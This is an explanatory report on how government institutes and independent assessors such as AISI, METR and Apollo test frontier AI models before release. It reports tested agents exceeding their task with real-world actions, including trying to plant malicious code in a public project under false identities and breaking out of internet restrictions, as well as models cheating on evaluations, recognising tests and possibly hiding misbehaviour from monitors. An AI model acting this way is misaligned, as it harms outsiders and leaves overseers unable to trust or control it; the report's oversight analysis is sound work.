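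Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so AISI could measure its hacking ability without the company's cooperation. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI thus needs less cooperation from a Chinese signatory with open models than from an American one with closed models. However, a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, so AISI can use tests at that stage to warn the public, but not to improve the release.

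### Zero Energy

One of AISI's published tests measures hacking ability using cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent must reach a target such as a protected piece of data. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then began building harder ranges.

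The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders followed many of the practices that real companies use to defend themselves. Unlike in earlier ranges, they planted no weakness for the model to find, so it had to discover its own way in.

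AISI tried three OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | No runs | – | – |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's head, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Testing has become cheap. At the median price, all twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. Access to the model and tests hard enough to be worth running are scarce. AISI now needs another such test, because when two models both succeed every time, they can be compared only on speed and cost.

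The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, cautions that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the product that the public uses. No defenders were watching the network and responding to the attack, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was tested under the same conditions and failed every time. The test is therefore good evidence of a large jump in ability between OpenAI's models, but weaker evidence of what would happen to a well-run company with staff on alert.

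AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber ability, the top level in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI defines that level in two ways. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second definition, since the network was hardened, the route was not planted and nobody helped. It provides little evidence about the first, which concerns many real systems, because it is a single simulated network.

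AISI produced its own evidence about a company's risk rating and published its conclusion, which goes well beyond the description of external involvement that Commitment VIII requires. This was an easy case because OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra the highest rating at its launch in mid-November, a few days after AISI's tests ended and about two weeks before AISI published. A harder case would be one in which a company rated a model too low and a government institute had results that contradicted the rating. Nothing obliges the institute to publish such results or the company to change its rating.

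Readers also cannot yet compare companies on this test, because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports only on OpenAI's models. The institute expects to test other developers' models in future.

### When the tested agents exceeded their task

Testing a capable model with its safeguards off is itself risky, as AISI discovered in July 2026. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

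AISI found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions outside their task that affected, or were meant to affect, real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

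These counts imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. They are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. AISI's errors also contributed, as faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

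AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. It made the incident public in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. After these changes, it could resume most of its work.

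AISI's disclosure was more candid than Commitment VIII requires of a company. It named the models, gave the number of actions and conceded that AISI had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. The incident nevertheless weakens the assumption that a model is safer once an outsider has it. A company that gives a tester a model without safeguards depends on the tester's precautions as well as its own, so it has a legitimate reason to ask about them first.

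### Access and the home government

AISI's position depends on companies continuing to find it useful. Companies get expert testing and can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined their models. AISI might be tempted to soften its findings so that it is invited back, but there is some evidence against this. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Six weeks later, OpenAI was still cooperating, and AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

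The larger threat to its access came from the US government, which had begun taking much more interest in who could use new models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An article on Lawfare, a law and national security website, described the result as in effect a licensing system (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

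In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through early-access programmes for cyber defence. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of the CNBC story. The denial may accurately describe the formal rules, but after the events of June, a company had good reason to treat a request from Washington as more than a suggestion.

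Outsiders also cannot easily tell how voluntary the American testing framework is. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not release details of it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The US government had become more involved in assessing models, but the public had learned little about how it assessed them.

In September, Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites press reports indicating that AISI would not get these models either. Two days later, Politico reported that this was because the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*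 (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

A senior US official defended the policy to Politico by saying that "they're American companies" and that it applied to every new frontier model. The administration also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). There is a case for some caution, because a model that can break into a hardened network is dangerous in the wrong hands and each additional organisation that holds an unprotected copy adds to the risk. AISI's own incident two months earlier would have been a better argument for delay than the companies' nationality. But the British testers were looking for the same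 dangers, and any weakness they found before release could have helped to protect American systems too.

The immediate effect on AISI was probably smaller than the headlines implied, because its riskiest cyber tests were on hold for all of September. It could still have tested the new models in other ways, such as for biological risks or the strength of their safeguards.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the block and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters got no immediate response from the president's representatives or either company, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had four days with the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which is consistent with the Telegraph's account, at least for OpenAI.

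The Seoul text gave AISI little basis for objecting. Britain is not the home government of any signatory, so Commitment I lets AISI take part only as a third party, if the company wants it, or as a body that the company's home government considers suitable. In September, the US government did not yet want AISI involved, and Anthropic appears to have gone along with that, which would not have broken the commitments.

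This arrangement makes some sense. A home government has legal authority over the company, can protect secrets, and would have to deal with many of the consequences of an accident. But it also has an interest in the company's success, which is explicit in the US centre's duty to resist foreign regulation. A foreign institute may be more detached about an American company's prospects, though it has national interests of its own. AISI's link to the NCSC strengthens its testing, but it also means that a company sharing a powerful hacking model with AISI is dealing with a body close to another country's intelligence services.

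People in nearly every country use these models or could be victims of their misuse, but the signatories are based in only six countries. Other governments must rely on the companies, on the governments of those six countries, or on tests of models that are already publicly available. AISI has not asked for more formal powers. In October 2026, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and would instead help the industry agree on good practice.

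Commitment VIII covers foreign testers more broadly than Commitment I, since it refers to "governments" without limiting them to home governments. It therefore covers AISI's involvement, and arguably also a decision to exclude AISI. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it disclosed that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Readers could infer that AISI was left out, but they had to learn from Politico that the White House had asked companies to make the British testers wait. A company fully answering Commitment VIII would explain this kind of government involvement.

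## Testing by independent assessors

Companies also give unreleased models to assessors outside government. METR, the non-profit that keeps the index of safety frameworks, measures how well AI agents work without supervision and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Like the government institutes, all three mainly assess the risks of the models. They have no government backing, however, and almost all their pre-release testing depends on companies' willingness to cooperate.

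### Who chooses whom, and who pays

The company normally picks the assessor, since only it can grant access to an unreleased model. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three reasons why a developer might want one. An assessor can confirm the company's own work by repeating a test or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It can apply different methods, which may expose a danger the company's staff missed. It can also supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity. The reason for involving an assessor affects how much it can challenge. For example, a biologist who helps design an internal test contributes to the company's assessment but may never see the company's conclusion.

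Few companies have made much use of METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships, all with Anthropic or OpenAI. METR wrote the other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, without the developers' involvement. Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have also given METR access or free use of their models, which brings the total to six of the twenty signatories, all American.

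In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic released the model. Britain's AISI had reportedly not received the model, and being American seems to have helped METR get access.

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It refuses money from AI companies and gifts from employees of the leading ones, but companies do give it "significant free tokens". This means free use of their models, which they normally charge for by the token (a fragment of text). METR uses the free tokens for its research and engineering as well as for its tests. Long runs with AI agents are expensive, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that soaring computing costs were putting pressure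 on assessors. If a company stopped giving METR free tokens, METR's other work would therefore suffer along with its work on that company.

Money from governments can also create a conflict: AISI, which wants METR to review its July 2026 incident, is one of METR's funders.

### Secrecy and control of the text

METR tested GPT-4 and an early Claude in 2023 under a non-disclosure agreement. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and no one formally expected them to affect the models' release. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR asks readers not to describe this work as an audit.

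METR now publishes its findings, but OpenAI has kept some control over them. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Both times it worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions or tone as a result of their review. But METR (2026) concedes that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

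Some review is justified because an assessor may see trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker, and may not recognise all of them. The redactions that METR has described look modest. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what it removed from its August 2025 report on GPT-5: details of OpenAI's answers to its questions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions, but readers cannot check that. OpenAI's right to block a report would matter most if an assessor found something that OpenAI badly wanted to keep quiet, which has not yet happened.

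METR restricts its own staff too. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may use only public information when commenting on a company. METR (2026) counts even confirming that it lacks access to a model as a possible slip, because people could work out which models it does have. These rules are a sensible way to protect the companies' secrets, but they also mean that METR will not usually reveal that a company has turned it away. The public therefore depends on the company to find out whether outsiders were involved, which is the "if at all" in Commitment VIII.

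### What the assessor receives

Charnock and colleagues point out that most outside tests have used a checkpoint through an API, which lets the assessor send requests to the model while it stays on the company's computers. The assessor sees what the model does but not how the company uses or guards it. Some assessors, including SecureBio, get versions without the usual safeguards.

The table compares two of METR's tests of OpenAI models with its first Frontier Risk Report, a broader assessment of four companies.

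| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models supplied** | Two checkpoints, the second of them final | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The final checkpoint and a version without safeguards |
| **Time** | Ten days from first access to draft report | Four-week assessment window | Not stated |
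| **Model's written reasoning** | Visible for some tests | Visible | Visible |
| **Private information** | Answers to a checklist | Models' abilities, internal use and monitoring of AI, pace of progress | Answers to a questionnaire, incidents, other test scores |
| **Control of the text** | OpenAI had to approve it | Companies could remove their private information but not veto the report | OpenAI had to approve it |
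| **Result** | Low risk from two specified threats, if OpenAI's answers were true | Small "rogue deployments" plausible, highly robust ones not | No robust measurement of ability |

Assessors can have very little time to test a model. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*. Two months later, METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for "a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted by Briefly.

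METR's diary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that even a two-week evaluation can leave little time for the main tests. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second one on the 7th. On the 11th, OpenAI said that the second checkpoint was final. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th, so the draft's main results came from about two days of testing, although the earlier work had presumably made those days more productive.

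METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent should have a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on software tasks of varying length. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the estimate was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. METR concluded that the model was a modest advance on GPT-5 and posed little risk of either speeding up AI research more than tenfold or surviving independently of human control.

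That conclusion also depended on what OpenAI told METR. A low score would be misleading if OpenAI had suppressed the model's abilities or kept back a tool that greatly improved its performance. METR asked about both, and also asked whether training had put direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. OpenAI said no to all three. METR published a summary of the answers and wrote that it had assumed they were true without verifying them. This is better than having no answers on record, since OpenAI would be caught out if one proved false, but it does not replace an independent check.

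By June 2026, METR had better access and a worse measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
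| **Leave out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as success** | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, leaving little to show where the curve should fall. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and it agreed with OpenAI that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. It based both conclusions on the long-term trend in AI abilities and, to a large extent, on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

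### When the model recognises the test

Apollo's work is also hard because a model that detects that it is being tested may behave well only during the test, and a tester checking for scheming must rule that out. Apollo could not get meaningful results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 because the model was too aware of being tested. More time with the same interface might not have helped much.

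Apollo did reach a result on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It gave the model a reason to underperform by leading it to believe that a high score might cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of these samples, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the good behaviour as reassuring and the suspicion as a reason for caution. Access to the reasoning mattered because the answers alone would have raised no concern. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo see its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

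Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them as often but mentioned them less. METR's findings are some evidence against the first explanation, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show "substantial situational awareness".

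METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, and had told METR about them. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably catch worse. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders testing a model through an API cannot tell whether it misbehaves less or has become better at hiding it. METR wrote that finding out would take "deep access to internal systems".

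### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which private information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

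METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

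The evidence on the agents' motives was mixed. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, sometimes egregiously, to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many cases of bad behaviour but varied in quality, and a determined adversary could disable or fool it. A METR researcher had done so while working inside Anthropic, as the next section describes. The best protection was that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read it. This protection depends on the reasoning being honest, and on that point METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained it to look legible.

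METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if a company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

No company had the right to approve the public report, which was a clear improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. However, each company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Each could also have its private information removed or anonymised. METR said it would flag a removal only if it considered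 the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that it accepted these terms because it needs good relationships with the companies. That need also affected the design of the exercise and how hard METR argued over redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the main one is unflattering to the industry. But the lack of comparisons is a serious gap in accountability, because readers who learn that monitoring varied in quality cannot identify the company with the worst monitoring and ask it to explain itself.

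The better terms did not immediately become standard. In June, a month after publishing a report that no company could veto, METR again needed OpenAI to approve its text on GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran a second exercise of the broader kind between August and October 2026.

### What makes an outside test sound

Several bodies have tried to define good practice, and they agree on much of the technique. An assessor should decide in advance what claim a test is meant to support, choose tasks that test that claim, and report the conditions and likely errors. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is the most specific, and distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capabilities, tests of its safeguards, and comparisons between models, because each needs a different set-up. It also asks assessors to check for cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance, broken tasks, and answers that the model could have seen in training.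 In METR's test of GPT-5.4, such checks cut the model's measured time horizon from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

OpenAI also reports that in an AISI test, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still rising at the limit. Under the playbook, an assessor should report such a result as a lower bound.

Government institutes have written more basic guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The paper is for third-party assessors, especially new ones, who use existing tests that a computer can mark. It advises them to check the automatic marking against human judgement on a sample, and to record every change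 they make to a test and why. The network leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice, an awkward question for assessors with little money. The paper also does not cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave. METR and Apollo mainly do these kinds of testing, so the guidance will help new assessors more than it will settle disputes between established assessors and developers.

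Assessors have begun to write their own standards. METR contributed to one called AEF-1, according to METR's *Careers*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, has also set minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments, as Charnock and colleagues note.

The sharper disagreements are about the terms of testing. The Frontier Model Forum, on the developers' side, accepts that assessors need independent judgement and suitable access. But it wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary", and only to assessors who have shown that they can protect it. METR wants clearer rules on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. The Forum has reason to worry about security, since METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR also has a point,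 because an assessor investigating an unexpected result cannot know in advance what information it will need, and under the Forum's rule the developer would probably decide what is necessary.

OpenAI's playbook covers in detail what assessors should publish about their methods, but not who pays them, who may edit their reports, or how many days they should get. A test can therefore meet every technical requirement in the playbook and still go unpublished if the company objects.

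They also differ over how to run the model. OpenAI asks those who test its models' abilities to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its software for coding agents, because users are likely to work with it. It found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software condensed earlier steps to keep the relevant details in view. In an earlier, rough comparison by METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, far below the 2 hours and 42 minutes it achieved with METR's own software. METR suspected that Codex suited a different kind of work. These results can both be right, and they suggest that an assessor looking for a model's limits should try more than one set-up, although the company controls how much time the assessor has to do so.

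### The limits of testing before release

Better tests would still come too late for some risks if they were run only just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a check before release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the people who buy them, but that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody may steal it, employees may secretly misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. It could do so even during training.

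Theft is the clearest example of a risk that remains even if a company withdraws a model from public use or stops using it internally, because a finished model is worth stealing for as long as it exists. METR therefore compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strict security before the work begins, not only before a product is released. It recommends that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and disclose how they will handle the risks.

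METR thinks pre-release tests are probably necessary for preventing misuse by customers and does not want companies to abandon them, but it objects that they get most of the attention.

The best objection to METR's position is that early tests can be less accurate. The Frontier Model Forum considers open-ended outside tests most valuable on models that are close to release or already public, because the results then reflect the product rather than a temporary flaw in development. METR's trouble with the faulty checkpoint in November 2025 is an example of such a flaw. Early tests may also miss abilities that the model gains later in training. But a later test, however accurate, cannot help against a theft that has already happened. The Forum's argument is a reason to test again before release, but a weak reason to delay testing until then.

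The demands of early testing are a harder objection to answer. Assessors already struggle to keep up with releases, and companies produce many more checkpoints than products. Each early test also gives another organisation access to a sensitive model. METR proposes assessing companies periodically, as in the Frontier Risk Report, and spending less effort on each launch. This would cover models that a company uses internally but never sells. However, it would give up an advantage of testing before a launch, when the company has a date and a decision ahead of it and an assessor who finds a serious flaw can at least ask for a delay.

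Forecasting could reduce the number of tests. In its November 2025 report, METR projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months if existing trends held. Its pessimistic estimate was a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. GPT-5.4 was later measured at about 6 hours, or roughly 13 if its cheating counted as success. Both figures were below the estimate, the second only narrowly. GPT-5.6 Sol then exceeded what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Forecasts like this can postpone testing for a while, but assessors still need tests that work when the forecast period ends.

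An incident in July 2026 strengthened METR's argument. During internal safety testing at OpenAI, the company's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No release was involved, so an outside test just before one would have come too late. But the incident also shows a risk in METR's remedy, because the testing itself gave the models the opportunity to break in. Running dangerous tests earlier will reduce the risk only if the company can contain the model during them, and an assessor working through an API cannot check that.

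## Outside checks on the framework and on whether it is followed

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not whether the company set its danger thresholds at the right level or whether its staff followed its safety framework. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for biological risks before employees start using it, but skips the test for one model that turns out to be harmless. An assessor who examines that model later will find nothing wrong, although the company broke its promise. To discover the breach, somebody has to check the company's internal records for evidence that the test was done.

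Judging whether a framework is adequate takes other evidence, such as the reasoning behind a threshold and the reasons for believing that the safeguards attached to it would work. Many of those safeguards are outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. For example, they depend on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

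### How a compliance review would work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a May 2025 paper by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, sets out how compliance reviews could work. In these reviews, an independent outsider assesses whether a company is following its own framework. An adequacy review would instead assess whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would keep the risks under control. Compliance reviews are common in finance, aviation, nuclear power, and oil and gas.

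Several kinds of organisation could do the work. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to examine a company's procedures, but probably know less about what makes a test for bioweapons risk convincing. METR and Apollo, which test AI models, have roughly the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing an accounting firm with a testing organisation. They also consider consultancies, law firms and specialists in AI or security audits.

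They sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and published policies, describes how a company intends to govern itself. A reviewer with only this information could confirm that a safety committee exists but not that it has met. Procedural information, such as internal reports, describes how the company puts its policies into practice. Operational information, including interviews with staff, shows whether people follow the procedures. Technical information comes from the models, code and monitoring systems themselves.

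The reviewer can check the company against the framework as written, or first translate the framework into a list of specific controls and check for each one. The translation matters because many of the promises are vague. For example, someone has to specify when consulting outside experts is "appropriate" and who decides.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions of a review:

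| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and a testing organisation | Big Four firm and subject specialists |
| **Evidence** | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| **Method** | Framework as written | Short list of controls | Full list of controls |
| **Published** | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
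| **Shared privately with key stakeholders** | Nothing specified | A summary report | Detailed results |
| **If the company falls short** | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be cheap, but it could mislead people. A company could truthfully announce that a well-known accounting firm had reviewed its compliance, even if the firm had found the company breaking its own rules. The two stronger versions come much closer to Bovens's definition of accountability, because the reviewer publishes a judgement and an unfavourable one has consequences.

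The main benefit is that companies would probably follow their frameworks more closely. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. The company's directors, who depend on managers for much of what they know, would also benefit, and so would its competitors. Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by comparison with what their rivals have released, so evidence that a rival is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to cut corners.

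The most serious drawback of outside review is the security risk. Reviewers may see how a company protects its models, and a leak of that information could help someone steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers third parties of every kind, so it provides little evidence of how dangerous reviewers are. Companies can reduce the risk by logging which files reviewers open, dividing sensitive material among them, and keeping documents in a secure room. Anthropic already holds an outside certification of its information security, which suggests that the need for secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse a review.

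Reviews also cost money and take staff time. Some of this burden is the same for companies of any size, so it would weigh most on small developers. A review can reach the wrong conclusion and falsely reassure people, particularly if employees are guarded with the reviewer.

### What became of the promised reviews

Homewood and colleagues name Anthropic and G42 as the two companies that had committed to compliance reviews, although G42's framework describes its yearly external review as a check on adequacy. It is unclear whether either company has held its promised review. Anthropic did not commit to publishing the result, so its silence does not show whether the review took place or how it went. Under Commitment VIII, companies are meant to explain how outsiders "are" involved. A company that announces a review but never reports on it has explained only how it plans to involve them.

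Outsiders have published reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but they address a different question. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems with the sample size, questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

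This was a real but limited check on Anthropic's reasoning. METR published an unfavourable verdict even though it depends on Anthropic's cooperation. It had seen some of the non-public evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage risk, METR had warned that its own methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Neither review was meant to establish whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures.

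### The dispute over whether anyone could do an audit

In 2024, an Anthropic employee argued in an online discussion that no third party was yet able to audit the company fully, so such an audit was a "fabricated option". The employee pointed out that Anthropic had promised to seek feedback from outside experts and to fund new assessors. A critic replied that Anthropic could give METR better access before releasing a model and let it publish its findings. An audit could also cover security or procedures, which require different skills from testing a model.

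A METR representative accepted part of the employee's case, saying that METR had few staff and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice. But METR saw companies' reluctance to share access and information as a bigger obstacle than its own capacity or expertise. This was especially true of less demanding work, such as commenting on a framework, going through a good-practice checklist, or placing a METR employee inside a company as an observer.

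Later events supported both sides. The most thorough kind of audit was still impossible in 2026, but when Anthropic gave one METR employee inside access that March, the employee found weaknesses in three weeks that the company had not known about.

### A fuller audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed audits much broader than a compliance review. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. One audit could therefore check both whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. It would cover four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

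The auditors would examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor tests one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a filter reliably blocks dangerous requests and conclude that the company has the danger under control, even though some of its internal systems run without the filter.

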